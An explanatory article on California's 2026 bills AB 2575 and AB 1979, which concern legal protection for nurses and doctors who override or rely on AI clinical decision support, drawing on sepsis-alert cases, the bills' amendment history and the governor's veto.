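# Legal protection for clinicians who override or follow AI recommendations

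## What is an AI override in medicine, and who can penalise a clinician for one?

Hospitals and clinics increasingly use clinical decision support systems, which are software that gives a prediction, classification or recommendation to aid a decision about a patient's care. Some are simple and decades old, but the legal disputes mostly concern systems that use artificial intelligence (AI), where a nurse or doctor may be unable to tell why the system produced its output. A clinician overrides the system by declining to act on its output or by acting against it, and relies on the system by acting on its output. Either choice can harm a patient, and either can lead to a penalty for the clinician. In 2026 the California legislature passed two bills on clinicians' freedom to make this choice. The governor signed AB 1979 and vetoed AB 2575, the more ambitious of the two.

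Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, had to decide whether to follow an alert that flagged one of her patients for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. She was sure the alert was wrong because the algorithm didn't account for the patient's leukaemia, which can disturb the white blood cell count, one of the signs clinicians check for sepsis. The Wall Street Journal published her account in June 2023, and Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* summarises it. As Beebe understood the hospital's rules, nurses had to follow a protocol after an alert, an override needed a physician's approval, and she could face discipline if she overrode the alert and was wrong. "I can't know why. I just have to do it," she told the Journal. She drew the patient's blood, which carried a risk of infection and an extra cost, and the test came back negative.

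UC Davis described its rules differently. It told the Journal that protocols such as the blood draw were recommended, not required, and that a nurse with strong doubts should use clinical judgment and contact the physician. It said nurses would face no discipline for an override unless it was "blatantly against standards of care". Both accounts may be honest, since nurses can feel compelled to follow a protocol that is officially optional. But the hospital's exception is large, because somebody has to decide afterwards which overrides fall into it.

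Other nurses read the rules as Beebe did. In a survey of 1,042 registered nurses by the union National Nurses United, which Becker's Hospital Review also reports, 24 percent said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were against their patients' interests. Of those roughly 250 nurses, 17 percent said they could override the algorithm, 31 percent said they could not, and 34 percent said they needed permission from a physician or supervisor. Because the union campaigns on this subject and the group is small, the figures are better evidence that some nurses feel unable to override AI freely than of how many hospitals restrict overrides.

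Beebe was right about her patient, but another nurse who was just as sure could be wrong, and sepsis can kill within hours. In one programme Scientific American covered, machine-learning warnings let clinicians begin treatment nearly two hours sooner. An override is unwarranted when the advice was right for the patient. The opposite danger is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without enough checking, even when it is wrong. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses at Sparrow Hospital in Lansing, Michigan, told the Journal that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations.

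Beebe checked, disagreed with the AI, and complied because she thought she had to, so her case was not automation bias. Legal protection could have freed her to act on her judgment, but it would do little for a nurse who never noticed a reason to doubt the AI. The two problems may still reinforce each other. Clinicians warned the Journal that people penalised for overriding the AI will start to rely on it more heavily.

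### What the software does, and what overriding it involves

The simplest decision support software applies fixed rules written by people. If a patient takes one drug and a doctor orders another that interacts with it, a warning appears on the ordering screen. The doctor overrides the warning by placing the order anyway, often after picking a reason from a menu. Such software may not count as AI in law. The text of AB 2575, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), defined AI as a system that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs", and software that only applies rules written by people arguably does not do this.

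A predictive score is based on patterns in past patients' data. Fortune's *1 in 3 Americans who die in hospital had sepsis* (2024) describes a deep-learning model that continuously monitors more than 150 variables for each patient, including vital signs, laboratory results, medications and medical history. When the model detects a high risk of sepsis, the electronic health record notifies the emergency department's nurses, who can relay the warning to physicians. The model sends no alert if it assigns higher confidence to another condition as the explanation for the pattern. Beebe thought her hospital's algorithm had missed an explanation of this kind, leukaemia.

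In practice, a nurse usually disputes the action a hospital has attached to an AI score rather than the score itself. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes the case of Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Henderson, Nevada. A sepsis flag appeared for an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure, and the charge nurse, following protocol, told Hart to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, which meant that her kidneys might not cope and the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the instruction, citing the alert, and Hart refused. A physician who overheard them ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding volume. (In Manila Bulletin's account, *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, the patient instead received a slow infusion of fluids.) By overriding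 the alert, Hart also refused a colleague's order, which an employer could treat as insubordination without mentioning the software.

Overrides are harder to see when the AI is a language model, which generates text. In Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575*, an emergency physician at the health system Kaiser Permanente described a tool that listens to the consultation, writes the clinical note and suggests diagnoses or treatments. The physician often wants to delete much of the suggested material because it can give minor symptoms almost as much weight as major ones. An override here is an edit to the draft, and unless the hospital keeps the original, there may be no record of what the software proposed. It would then be hard to prove that an employer punished the doctor for rejecting it. Sarah Rahman, a doctor at Highland Hospital in Oakland, pointed out in the same article that such a tool can produce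 a slightly different note each time.

Some newer systems act with little human input. Scientific American gives the examples of adjusting a patient's oxygen flow and reordering an emergency room's queue. To override one of these, a clinician has to notice what it is doing and step in. Most decision support still only gives advice, and US federal policy distinguishes between software that supports a clinician's judgment and software that replaces it. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, sets out when certain software is exempt from regulation as a device. Among other conditions, the software must support a professional's judgment without replacing or directing it, and must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation.

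### Who can impose a penalty

**The employer** decides first and can act fastest. The California Nurses Association's *A.B. 2575* (2026), a fact sheet from a union that co-sponsored the bill, lists what nurses fear if they deviate from automated guidance: discipline, performance penalties and consequences for their workload. The most severe penalty is dismissal, and most American workers without a union contract can lose their jobs for any reason the law does not forbid. Beebe has more protection. Her union's contract with her employer, which the University of California (2025) publishes, has articles on discipline and discharge, grievances and arbitration, so a manager's decision may not be final. It also has an article on new technology. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *25,000 U of California nurses ratify 4-year contract*, the union says the agreement involves nurses in selecting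 and designing AI tools.

**A patient's lawsuit.** A jury usually decides a malpractice claim that goes to trial, and the clinician can lose money and reputation, although an employer often answers in law for its staff and pays. California limits damages for non-financial harm such as pain. The patient has to prove negligence, which the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 500. Medical Negligence* (2024), part of the state's model instructions for juries, breaks into four elements. Suppose that Beebe had refused to draw the blood and the patient did have sepsis:

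1. *Duty.* A nurse owes her patient the skill, prudence and diligence that other members of the profession commonly have and use. Nobody would seriously dispute that Beebe owed this to a patient in her care.
2. *Breach of the standard of care.* The standard is what a reasonably careful clinician of the same kind would do in the circumstances. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 504. Standard of Care for Nurses* (2024), the jury compares a nurse with other nurses, never with physicians, and normally relies on expert witnesses to learn what those nurses would have done. The experts would argue over whether leukaemia was a good enough reason to discount the alert.
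3. *Causation.* The patient must show that the breach more probably than not caused the injury. If the infection had already gone too far for earlier treatment to help, the claim fails at this point, however careless the nurse was.
4. *Damage.* Some loss or injury must result. In the real case the patient had an unnecessary blood draw and perhaps a bill, which is hardly enough to sue over.

Anyone can complain to the **licensing board**, the state body that licenses the clinician. The California Board of Registered Nursing's *What is the Enforcement Program?* describes the process for nurses. Investigators gather evidence and, if the case is serious, the Attorney General's Office prepares formal charges. After a hearing, an administrative law judge proposes a decision, which the nine-member Board may adopt, modify or reject. The Board can suspend or revoke the nurse's licence, or put the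 nurse on probation. For minor violations, its executive officer can issue a fine, normally of up to $2,500 and in some circumstances $5,000, according to the California Department of Consumer Affairs. Discipline stays on the nurse's record permanently, and the public can see it.

The California Board of Registered Nursing's *Standards of Competent Performance* (1995) could count against a nurse who obeys an alert as well as one who ignores it. Under them, a nurse should form her own assessment by observing the patient, and act as the patient's advocate by trying to change decisions that go against the patient's interests. A nurse who thinks an alert is wrong but says nothing may fall short of these standards.

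**Hospital peer review** is a formal review of a clinician's competence or conduct, usually by fellow professionals on the hospital's medical staff. The reviewers can restrict or end a doctor's staff privileges, the permission to treat patients at that hospital. FindLaw's *California Code, Business and Professions Code* (2025) allows the hospital's governing body to act itself if the reviewers fail to act when it directs them to. The 2018 version of the statute, reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 805* (2019), requires the hospital to report a clinician to the state licensing agency within 15 days if it ends their privileges for reasons of patient safety, or restricts them for a total of 30 days or more in a year. The statute covers physicians, dentists, physician assistants and several other professions, but not registered nurses. Beebe would therefore not have faced this penalty, but a physician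 who approved her override could.

### Four legal tools

Legislators who want to protect clinicians have four main tools, and they do quite different jobs.

An *employment protection* forbids an employer from punishing a worker for a specified act. AB 2575 would have barred retaliation or discrimination "based solely on" a worker's override of, or reliance on, a system's output. Workers could have complained to the Labor Commissioner, who enforces state labour law. Because of the word "solely", a hospital could still have disciplined a nurse for failing to meet the standard of care. The bill would not have affected malpractice suits or licensing boards.

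A *malpractice safe harbour* protects a clinician from liability for damages if she meets stated conditions. For example, a legislature might protect a nurse who examined the patient, recorded her reasons and told a physician immediately. An injured patient who cannot recover damages from the nurse must recover them from the hospital or the AI developer, or go uncompensated.

A *rule barring a defendant from blaming the clinician* applies when a patient sues the developer of an AI system or the deployer that put it into use, usually a hospital. The defendant may argue that a nurse should have caught the error. If a court treats her failure as a superseding cause, a later act that breaks the link between the original wrong and the harm, the defendant escapes liability altogether. AB 2575 would have removed that defence, but it would still have allowed evidence of comparative fault, the division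 of responsibility by percentage, so a jury could have assigned the nurse a share of the fault.

From 1 January 2027, AB 1979 will require health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that licensed providers can still exercise independent professional judgment when an AI system informs a patient's care (GovBuddy, *AB 1979*, 2026). The section that creates this *duty to preserve judgment* does not ban retaliation.

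For Beebe, the effect of each tool depends on which way she chose and what went wrong.

| Legal tool | She refuses the blood draw and the patient has sepsis | She draws the blood and the patient gets an infection from it |
|---|---|---|
| Employment protection (as in AB 2575) | Removes discipline for the override alone. Leaves the lawsuit and the licensing board. | Removes discipline for reliance alone. Leaves the lawsuit and the licensing board. |
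| Malpractice safe harbour | Removes damages if she met the conditions. Leaves the employer and, unless the statute covers it too, the board. | The same, but only if the statute protects reliance as well as overrides. |
| Bar on blaming the clinician (as in AB 2575) | Removes nothing. She did override, so there is no failure to override for anyone to blame. | Stops the developer or hospital from escaping entirely by pointing to her. Leaves her own liability, the employer and the board. |
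| Duty to preserve judgment (as in AB 1979) | Removes no penalty directly. Gives her an argument if the hospital disciplines her. | Removes no penalty directly. Gives her an argument that the hospital left her no real choice. |

A doctor in her place could be less protected under the first of these rules. Many doctors hold privileges at a hospital that does not employ them, and a ban that applies to employers might not cover a medical staff committee that restricts those privileges after an override. If the restriction lasted long enough, the hospital would have to report the doctor to the licensing agency, whose powers AB 2575 would not have changed.

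## What would California's AB 2575 have protected, and why was it vetoed?

Liz Ortega, a Democrat from Hayward who chairs the Assembly's labour committee, introduced AB 2575 in February 2026. The California Nurses Association and the California Federation of Labor Unions proposed the bill and campaigned for it as its sponsors. Legislators amended it nine times before both houses passed it on 31 August. The enrolled text, the final version sent to the governor, had two parts. A new section of the Civil Code would have limited what developers and hospitals could argue when patients sued them. Sections 2820 and 2821 of the Labor Code would have limited what an employer could do to a clinician who overrode an AI recommendation. The governor objected to the Labor Code sections.

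### What the final text covered

The enrolled text, which GovBuddy reproduces, covers AI systems whose output helps clinicians decide on diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. A sepsis score clearly qualifies, and so does a note-writing tool that suggests diagnoses. The definition excludes appointment booking, reminders, patient education and payment processing, unless the software does something that requires a professional licence. It probably also excludes software that assigns nurses to patients, because that affects staffing rather than one patient's treatment, although the nurses' union had complained about such software. Section 2820 also defines "automated decision system" and "generative artificial intelligence", which are left over from a broader definition that legislators had dropped, but section 2821 uses neither term.

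The protection would have covered "a worker providing direct patient care" who was using professional judgment within their scope of practice, meaning the tasks their licence allows. Section 2820 doesn't define "worker", "employer" or "direct patient care". A bedside nurse would easily have qualified, but a radiologist who reads scans in another building might have had to argue that their work counted as direct patient care.

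The ban on retaliation applied only if an employer acted "based solely on" such a worker's override or reliance. A hospital could have dismissed a nurse partly for an override without breaking the rule, as long as another reason, such as repeated lateness, was genuine.

The bill also left seven duties in place. A worker still had to:

- meet the standard of care;
- stay within their scope of practice;
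- obey the state's ban on discrimination by licensed professionals;
- exercise independent professional judgment;
- follow standard operating procedures and other written policies of the employer or a government agency;
- comply with the state regulation on how hospital nurses plan and carry out care;
- comply with the bylaws and rules of the hospital's medical staff.

By itself, the duty to follow written policies could have let hospitals avoid the protection. A hospital could have adopted a policy that nurses must act on every alert, then disciplined a nurse who overrode one for breaking the policy. A separate clause prevented this by excluding from the duties any policy that requires a worker "to accept, defer to, or refrain from overriding" the software's output.

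The Labor Commissioner would have investigated workers' complaints, with the power to order temporary relief while a case was pending, issue a citation with a civil penalty, and sue the employer. The Commissioner would have had to decide only whether the employer retaliated because of the override or the reliance. The Commissioner could have considered evidence that the employer had another reason, such as a breach of the standard of care, but would not have had to rule on whether the breach happened, so a nurse could in principle have won her complaint and still lost her licence for the same conduct.

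### How three clinicians would have fared

Suppose a nurse judges a sepsis alert to be false and doesn't act on it, and her employer sends her a dismissal letter giving the override as the reason. She provides direct care, her licence covers assessing patients, and the employer gave no other reason, so she should win.

Few hospitals, however, would write such a letter. A careful manager would write that she failed to recognise sepsis, which is an alleged breach of the standard of care. The same act could be described as an override or a clinical error, and the Commissioner would have had to decide which was the employer's real reason for dismissing her. Useful evidence would include how the hospital had treated nurses who missed sepsis when no alert had appeared, and whether anybody had reviewed the patient's chart before the dismissal. If the hospital had dismissed nurses for missing sepsis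 only when they had also overridden the software, the clinical explanation would look like a pretext.

AB 2575 would have protected a nurse whether her override turned out well or badly for the patient, provided the override was the only reason for punishing her. But a bad outcome would have made it easier for the hospital to argue that she had been careless.

If the nurse's override also broke a written protocol, whether the hospital could discipline her for the breach would depend on the protocol's wording. It could if the protocol required a blood draw for any patient with a fever and a fast pulse, because that duty has nothing to do with AI. If the protocol instead required a blood draw whenever the software raised an alert, it would be requiring her to accept the output, so the hospital couldn't use the breach as a separate reason to discipline her.

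Many protocols would probably fall somewhere in between. One might require a nurse who disagrees with an alert to call a physician and record her reasons. That would slow an override but not forbid it, so she would probably still have a duty to follow the protocol. A rule that bars her from overriding until a physician approves is harder to classify, because it makes her refrain at least for a while, and policies that require a worker to refrain from overriding are excluded from that duty. Melissa Beebe, the oncology nurse in Sacramento, believed her hospital had such a rule.

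Adam Hart, the emergency nurse who refused to start fluids, defied a colleague's spoken instruction rather than a written policy. The seven duties don't mention spoken instructions, but an employer could offer the Commissioner any alternative reason for its action, even one unrelated to those duties. Hart's hospital could therefore have called his refusal insubordination. He might have replied that his colleague was simply passing on the alert. Section 2821 doesn't settle who would have won.

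A physician who wasn't a hospital employee would have had much less protection. If the medical staff restricted a surgeon's privileges after an override, she could not have complained to the Commissioner, because the ban covered only employers. She could have cited the opening of section 2821, which declares it state policy that workers providing direct care be free to use their professional judgment, but that declaration carried no penalty. The duty to comply with the medical staff's bylaws would also have counted against her. A doctor employed by the hospital could have complained about a dismissal or a pay cut, though the medical staff could have cited its bylaws as the reason for restricting her privileges.

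### How the bill shrank between March and August

AB 858, a 2021 California bill, was probably a forerunner of this approach. It would have let hospital workers override health information technology and clinical guidelines in a patient's interest, but it did not become law. AB 2575's Labor Code article was headed "Health Information Technology: Worker Rights", which fits the broader subject of AB 858 better than it fits AI.

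The March version of AB 2575 was also broad. According to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment (2026), it protected an override, or even a request to override, if the worker judged the override appropriate for the patient. A nurse's own judgment would nearly have decided the case, leaving a hospital little room to argue that a careful nurse would have acted differently. Another early analysis from the California Legislature describes a ban on employers using technology "to replace or eliminate" a worker's professional judgment.

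By 9 April the bill also contained a declaration that workers should not be penalised for relying in good faith on technology their employer had selected or approved. Unlike the ban on retaliation, the declaration wasn't limited to penalties from employers. It created no defence by itself, but a nurse facing a lawsuit or a licensing case after following bad advice could have cited it.

The bill lost both the declaration and the ban on replacing judgment within two weeks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) heard the bill on 21 April, and Ortega agreed to a list of amendments to meet opponents' concerns. TechNet, which represents technology companies, and two allied groups had objected that the meaning of "replacing" judgment was unclear. They gave the example of radiology, where software that detects tumours has long done part of the radiologist's work and is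 generally well regarded. The example is fair, because any useful decision support takes over some judgment, and a hospital's lawyers would have struggled to say how much the bill allowed.

The same amendments rewrote the ban on retaliation. They removed the condition about the worker's own judgment and the protection for merely requesting an override. They added the words "based solely on" and the duties to meet the standard of care, stay within scope of practice and exercise independent judgment. This was the most important change of the year because the earlier version largely relied on the clinician's judgment, and the new one allowed her employer to dispute her competence.

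The disclosure duties lasted longer. The early April version of the bill would have required hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to give staff a written notice about each tool, covering who developed and funded it, its intended patients and users, its inputs, how it generated outputs, the demographic make-up of its training data, its known biases, and how it was validated. Staff would have received the notice at least 90 days before a new tool went into use. Patients would have received a plain-language version linked to their health record. The notice would also have had to mention that workers may override the tool.

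The April amendments removed the patients' version of the notice and the items on funding. By 18 June, the bill no longer included the statement about the right to override or required hospitals to send anyone a full notice (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2026). Instead, hospitals would have had to keep an inventory of their systems from July 2027 and give summaries to clinicians who asked. In August, legislators deleted the disclosure section.

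That deletion weakened the rest of the bill, which would still have protected a nurse's judgment but would not have given her the information she needed to exercise it. Beebe complained that she couldn't know why the alert had appeared. A nurse who knew that a sepsis model had never been tested on leukaemia patients would have a reason to override it, and could cite that in the record if her employer challenged her.

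Workers also made some gains in August. That month's changes added the clause on policies that require deference, the Commissioner's duty to enforce the article, and the power to order temporary relief. Until then a worker had only a right to complain. Hospitals gained the duties to follow written policies and medical staff bylaws in the same month, so the final text looks like the product of a bargain.

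| Provision | Text of 9 April | Text of 18 June | Enrolled text, 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on retaliation | Covers overrides the worker judges appropriate, and compliance with approved technology | Covers action "based solely on" an override or reliance | Same as June |
| Workers' remaining duties | None listed | Standard of care, scope of practice, independent judgment | These, plus written policies, medical staff bylaws and two others |
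| Employer policies that require deference | No provision | No provision | Do not count as a duty |
| Good-faith reliance | Declared as state policy | Removed | Removed |
| Technology that replaces judgment | Banned | Removed | Removed |
| Disclosure | Detailed notice to staff and patients | Inventory and summaries on request | Removed |
| Labor Commissioner | Workers may complain | Workers may complain | Must enforce, but need not rule on clinical duties |

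### The evidence that employers press clinicians to defer

Ortega told the privacy committee that employers pressure healthcare workers to defer to AI systems that may be opaque, wrong or biased, and that workers risk professional and legal blame when they follow recommendations that fail. The nurses' union wrote that AI tools now generate treatment recommendations, discharge prompts and scores for how sick each patient is. The labour federation added an estimate that 65 percent of US hospitals use AI tools, most often to predict how inpatients will fare. These claims show that many clinicians encounter AI advice at work, but not what happens to those who reject it. The letters the committee quotes name no clinician whom an employer punished for an override.

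The best numbers come from the National Nurses United survey, which measured how many nurses believed they could not freely override an algorithm. It did not measure what happened to nurses who overrode one. Some of the nurses who believed this may have misread their hospital's rules, as UC Davis suggested Beebe had.

Neither individual case shows an employer punishing a clinician for overriding an AI recommendation. Beebe followed the alert. Hart refused, and a physician promptly took his side.

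Still, there may be a problem even if few clinicians have been punished. If nurses believe they could be fired for overriding the AI, most will comply, and the employer will never need to punish anyone. The sponsors could reasonably say that this is the harm they wanted to prevent. But the Commissioner could have acted only after an employer had punished somebody, so the law would have helped a nurse who complies out of fear only if she had heard of it and trusted it to protect her.

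The privacy committee's analysis is more persuasive on why clinicians sometimes ought to override AI recommendations. One hospital trained models on the records of 15,000 pneumonia patients to find those at greatest risk. One of the most accurate models recommended treating patients with asthma outside the hospital because they were less likely to die in the data. Their death rate was lower because doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia dangerous and gave them extra care. The hospital's staff caught the error during testing. If they had missed it, an accurate model would have given lethal advice, and any experienced nurse would have been right to ignore it.

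The committee also describes a calculator, introduced in 2007, that estimated a woman's chance of a safe vaginal birth after a caesarean. A 2017 study found that it predicted lower success for Black and Latino patients than for similar white women, and that doctors who relied on these biased predictions performed more caesareans on those patients. The early versions of AB 2575 expressly protected overrides needed to comply with civil rights law, which would have helped a doctor who distrusted the calculator. The final text dropped that wording but kept the duty not to discriminate.

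### What hospitals and physicians objected to

Opponents of AB 2575 included the California Hospital Association, the California Medical Association, the state's radiologists and pathologists, device makers, technology companies and the Chamber of Commerce. The physicians' groups opposed the bill even though it would have protected some physicians. The unions had support from Consumer Watchdog, Health Access California and Oakland Privacy, among others. The California State Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) shows that staff at that licensing body recommended taking no position.

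The coalition put its case to senators on 18 August, in the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026). Legislators amended the bill three more times after that date, so the letter doesn't reliably describe the version the governor received. Its main objection was that a worker would have "unrestrained authority" to override a system without review or supervision. This would have been a serious objection to the March text, but it mostly fails against the enrolled text. A hospital could still have required a nurse to notify a physician, write down her reasons and follow every written policy that didn't require deference to the system. It could also have reviewed each override afterwards.

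Part of the charge is still valid, though. A hospital might have good evidence that a particular AI system detects sepsis better than its nurses do, and want to forbid staff from ignoring its alerts. Under the enrolled text, the hospital could not have enforced such a rule through discipline. It could only have waited for an override and then argued that the override breached the standard of care. Whether that would have been a loss for patients depends on how good the software is and how often clinicians are wrong to reject it.

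The coalition's other main objection was that hospitals could no longer correct clinicians' mistakes, because peer review or discipline would expose the hospitals to liability. In July, the California Hospital Association's *Urge Senators to Oppose Assembly Bill 2575* (2026) had warned, for example, that a hospital would be unable to act if a clinician wrongly overrode an accurate alert and the patient was harmed.

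Whether that is true depends on why the override was wrong. If no careful nurse would have ignored the alert, the nurse breached the standard of care, and the hospital could have disciplined her for that. This was already the case when the association wrote its talking points, because the bill had included the duty to meet the standard of care since April. If a careful nurse might well have made the same mistake, the override would have been the hospital's only ground for discipline, and the bill would have protected her. The sponsors would presumably accept that result, because punishing reasonable mistakes teaches nurses to obey the software even when an alert may be false.

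For doctors, the peer review objection was weaker still. The medical staff, not an employer, usually decides on a doctor's privileges, and the final text expressly preserved duties under the medical staff's bylaws. For nurses, the bill's effect was less certain because section 2821 didn't define retaliation. Dismissal and demotion would count, but it was unclear whether compulsory retraining after an override would, and a cautious hospital could have avoided requiring it. Each complaint would also have taken up the hospital's time and incurred legal fees, whatever the result.

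Legislators removed the whole disclosure section, which gave the coalition everything it wanted on that issue. The coalition had complained that hospitals would have to fill in categories meant for modern AI even for old software to which they didn't apply. Oakland Privacy had replied that it was better to err on the side of more information in a matter of life and death, but had offered to streamline the list. Legislators also narrowed the definition of the software. In early April it included tools based on clinical guidelines, which would have covered the simple drug warnings that opponents said had worked well for years. The enrolled definition required an AI system.

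The California Hospital Association still opposed the bill, and its page *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)* lists a request for a veto. The page still describes the bill as prohibiting a hospital from taking adverse action "even when a patient is harmed". That is accurate only for reasonable mistakes, because the bill would not have protected careless ones.

### The veto

Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on 30 September. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports that he objected in his veto message that the ban on retaliation would make the Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards outside that office's expertise. According to the same report, he did not adopt the coalition's claim that overrides would go unsupervised. He did not discuss the bill's other part, on the defences open to developers and hospitals, so his view of it is unknown.

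Legislators had anticipated the governor's objection, or a similar one. In August they added paragraph (b)(3) of section 2821, under which the Commissioner need not "adjudicate or make a final determination" on whether a worker met the standard of care or any of the other duties. On the face of the text, then, the governor vetoed the bill over a task the Commissioner could have declined.

In many cases the Commissioner could have declined to decide the medical question. The legal question was why the employer acted, and an employer can act for a clinical reason even if it is mistaken about the medicine. If the manager's emails complain that the nurse "never does what the system says", an investigator can infer the motive without knowing anything about sepsis. Nor does an investigator need medical knowledge to assess the timing of the dismissal or how the hospital treated other nurses.

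Cases with less evidence would have been harder. Suppose the only evidence is the hospital's statement that the nurse's assessment was incompetent. The Commissioner could test whether the hospital means it by asking how plausible the criticism is. If every experienced nurse would have done what she did, the statement is probably a pretext. But to know that, the Commissioner would have to learn what experienced nurses do, which means examining the standard of care even if the final decision avoids ruling on it.

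The bill would have protected workers only when they acted within their scope of practice, but scope of practice was one of the duties the Commissioner didn't have to rule on. If an employer disputed whether a worker had met this condition, the Commissioner could have left the question undecided, even though the worker's claim depended on it.

The governor identified a real difficulty, but it seems too small to justify rejecting the bill on its own. In malpractice trials, lay juries decide what a careful nurse would have done, with help from expert witnesses, and their verdicts bind the parties. The Commissioner would have decided a narrower question and had no power over the nurse's licence. Newsom might have answered that a jury hears its experts in a full trial, while the Commissioner could have ordered temporary relief before any hearing had finished.

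The bill's opponents partly created this difficulty. Under the March text, whether an override was protected depended largely on the worker's own judgment, so there was less need to compare it with a professional standard. Hospitals objected that this was subjective, and legislators responded by preserving the duty to meet the standard of care. This gave every employer a clinical defence that somebody had to assess. A future bill could keep that defence but send the clinical question to the nursing board or an independent expert, leaving the Commissioner to decide only the employer's motive. That would address the stated reason for the veto, but the process would be slower for a nurse who has already lost her job.

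National Nurses United said in a news release, carried by Targeted News Service, that the veto gave hospital corporations "a green light to discipline nurses" who override unsafe AI. But Sandy Reding, the president of the California Nurses Association, called it "a historic day in California" because Newsom had signed other bills that unions wanted. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, counts seven of the nine bills on labour's list as signed. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the state labour federation, welcomed the signed bills and said there was still work to do on AI in healthcare. One of the seven, AB 1979, may have eased the disappointment for nurses in particular because it includes a duty to preserve judgment.

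The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, though it rarely does. The Assembly approved the final text 51 to 16, three votes short of the 54 needed for an override. Ortega or another member could also introduce a new bill, which a different governor would decide on because Newsom's term ends in January (ABC News, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026).

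## What protection does California law give without AB 2575?

On the day he vetoed AB 2575, the governor signed AB 1979, which gives clinicians some protection starting 1 January 2027. Older laws against retaliation already give them more. But none of these laws expressly forbids employers from punishing clinicians for overriding an AI recommendation. A nurse who loses her job for ignoring a sepsis alert has to bring her case under a law written for another purpose, usually to protect people who complain.

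### What AB 1979 requires

AB 1979, written by Assemblymember Mia Bonta and sponsored by the California Nurses Association, partly extends medical privacy law to health chatbots. It also includes section 22758.5 of the Business and Professions Code, which GovBuddy reproduces. Under that section, whenever the output of a clinical decision support system informs a patient's care, a health facility, clinic or doctor's office must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment".

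The section does not define "reasonable steps". They might include telling staff in writing that they may disagree with an alert, training them to recognise when the software is unreliable, and leaving them enough time to check. A rule that nurses must act on every alert would be hard to defend. A rule requiring a physician's approval for an override, which Melissa Beebe believed her hospital had, is a closer case. The hospital could argue that a nurse still exercises her own judgment because she can put her view to the physician. A nurse could answer that her judgment is not independent if it has no effect until someone else agrees.

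The duty covers providers licensed or certified under one division of the code, including doctors, nurses and pharmacists. Paramedics are licensed under a different code, so the duty probably does not protect them.

AB 1979 also bars a facility from using AI to independently perform a clinical function that the law reserves for licensed professionals, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one. A facility would break the second rule if its software told an unlicensed assistant how to carry out a nursing assessment. An ordinary sepsis alert breaks neither rule, because it goes to a nurse, who decides what to do next. The rules are harder to apply to systems that act within limits a clinician has set, such as one that adjusts a patient's oxygen. The hospital would argue that such a system carries out the clinician's decision and so does not act independently.

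The section has two exceptions. It allows trainees to use AI tools in a supervised course of study, and it does not cover automated documentation and communication that involve no professional judgment, such as reminders and notices that a health record has changed. A note-writing tool that suggests diagnoses would not qualify for the second exception, since choosing a diagnosis takes judgment.

California law already allows only licensed humans to practise medicine, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). In a January 2025 legal advisory, the Attorney General also warned that using AI to override licensed providers' decisions about what patients need may violate the state's ban on corporations practising medicine (quoted in a legislative analysis reproduced in CalMatters Digital Democracy's *AB 1979*, 2026). A doctor under pressure to follow the software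 could cite that warning, but the advisory does not bind courts and does not itself give a dismissed clinician a right to sue.

### How a near-ban became a duty

The March version of the bill would have prohibited AI "for any activity requiring the use of professional judgment". The Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026) lists assessing patients, educating them and handing them over to another clinician among those activities. Read literally, the text would have outlawed the sepsis alert, leaving clinicians with no alert to override.

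The nurses' union defended this version as a "human in command" standard. It rejected the more familiar "human in the loop" approach, arguing that it lets AI make the decision and the clinician just sign off. The California Medical Association replied that the bill would ban useful tools even when a physician was supervising them directly, which was true of the March wording.

Bonta then narrowed the ban to AI that would "replace" professional judgment. A coalition of hospitals, physicians and health plans called this too vague. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026) proposed a different approach, which the bill adopted in late April. The amended bill would have required facilities to ensure that no clinical decision was "based solely" on a system's output, and that a licensed professional exercised independent judgment when reviewing and approving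 any decision based on that output.

In June, legislators replaced the bill's requirement that a professional "exercises" judgment with one that she "retains the ability" to exercise it. They changed the bill again on 2 July. The text reproduced by the California State Board of Behavioral Sciences shows that they deleted the ban on decisions based solely on AI, reduced the duty to "ensure" to a duty to take reasonable steps, and added the ban on AI independently performing licensed functions.

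That change matters a lot for automation bias. Under the April text, a hospital would have broken the law if a nurse followed an alert without thinking, because the decision would have rested on the software alone. Under the final text, the hospital complies if it takes reasonable steps to leave her free to use her own judgment. AB 1979 therefore protects clinicians who want to use their judgment without requiring them to do so.

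### Why the hospitals stopped opposing it

Farouk (2026), the California Hospital Association's vice president for state advocacy, set out the association's objections to the bill in *CHA Position* on 19 May. He argued that the bill's definitions covered almost everything clinicians do with AI, from a deterioration score to a discharge summary, and that a hospital would be legally responsible for something only the individual clinician could do. His third objection concerned the state's rules on sharing patient records. Hospitals use software to sort and present those records, and he said they would have had to prove that clinicians were not relying on it alone.

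The second objection was the best of the three. A hospital can give a nurse time, training and permission to disagree, but it cannot make her weigh an alert. If she approves one after ten seconds, her manager has no obvious way to tell whether she did.

The California Hospital Association still opposed AB 1979 in its letter of 24 June (*AB 1979 (Bonta)*, 2026), but it was neutral by 30 July. Farouk (2026), in *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, attributed the change to the July amendments without saying which ones mattered. The new duty to take reasonable steps answered his point about responsibility, because a hospital controls its own policies and training. Deleting the words "based solely" removed most of the conflict over patient records. The definition of the software was still broad in July, so its breadth was probably not what had kept the hospitals opposed.

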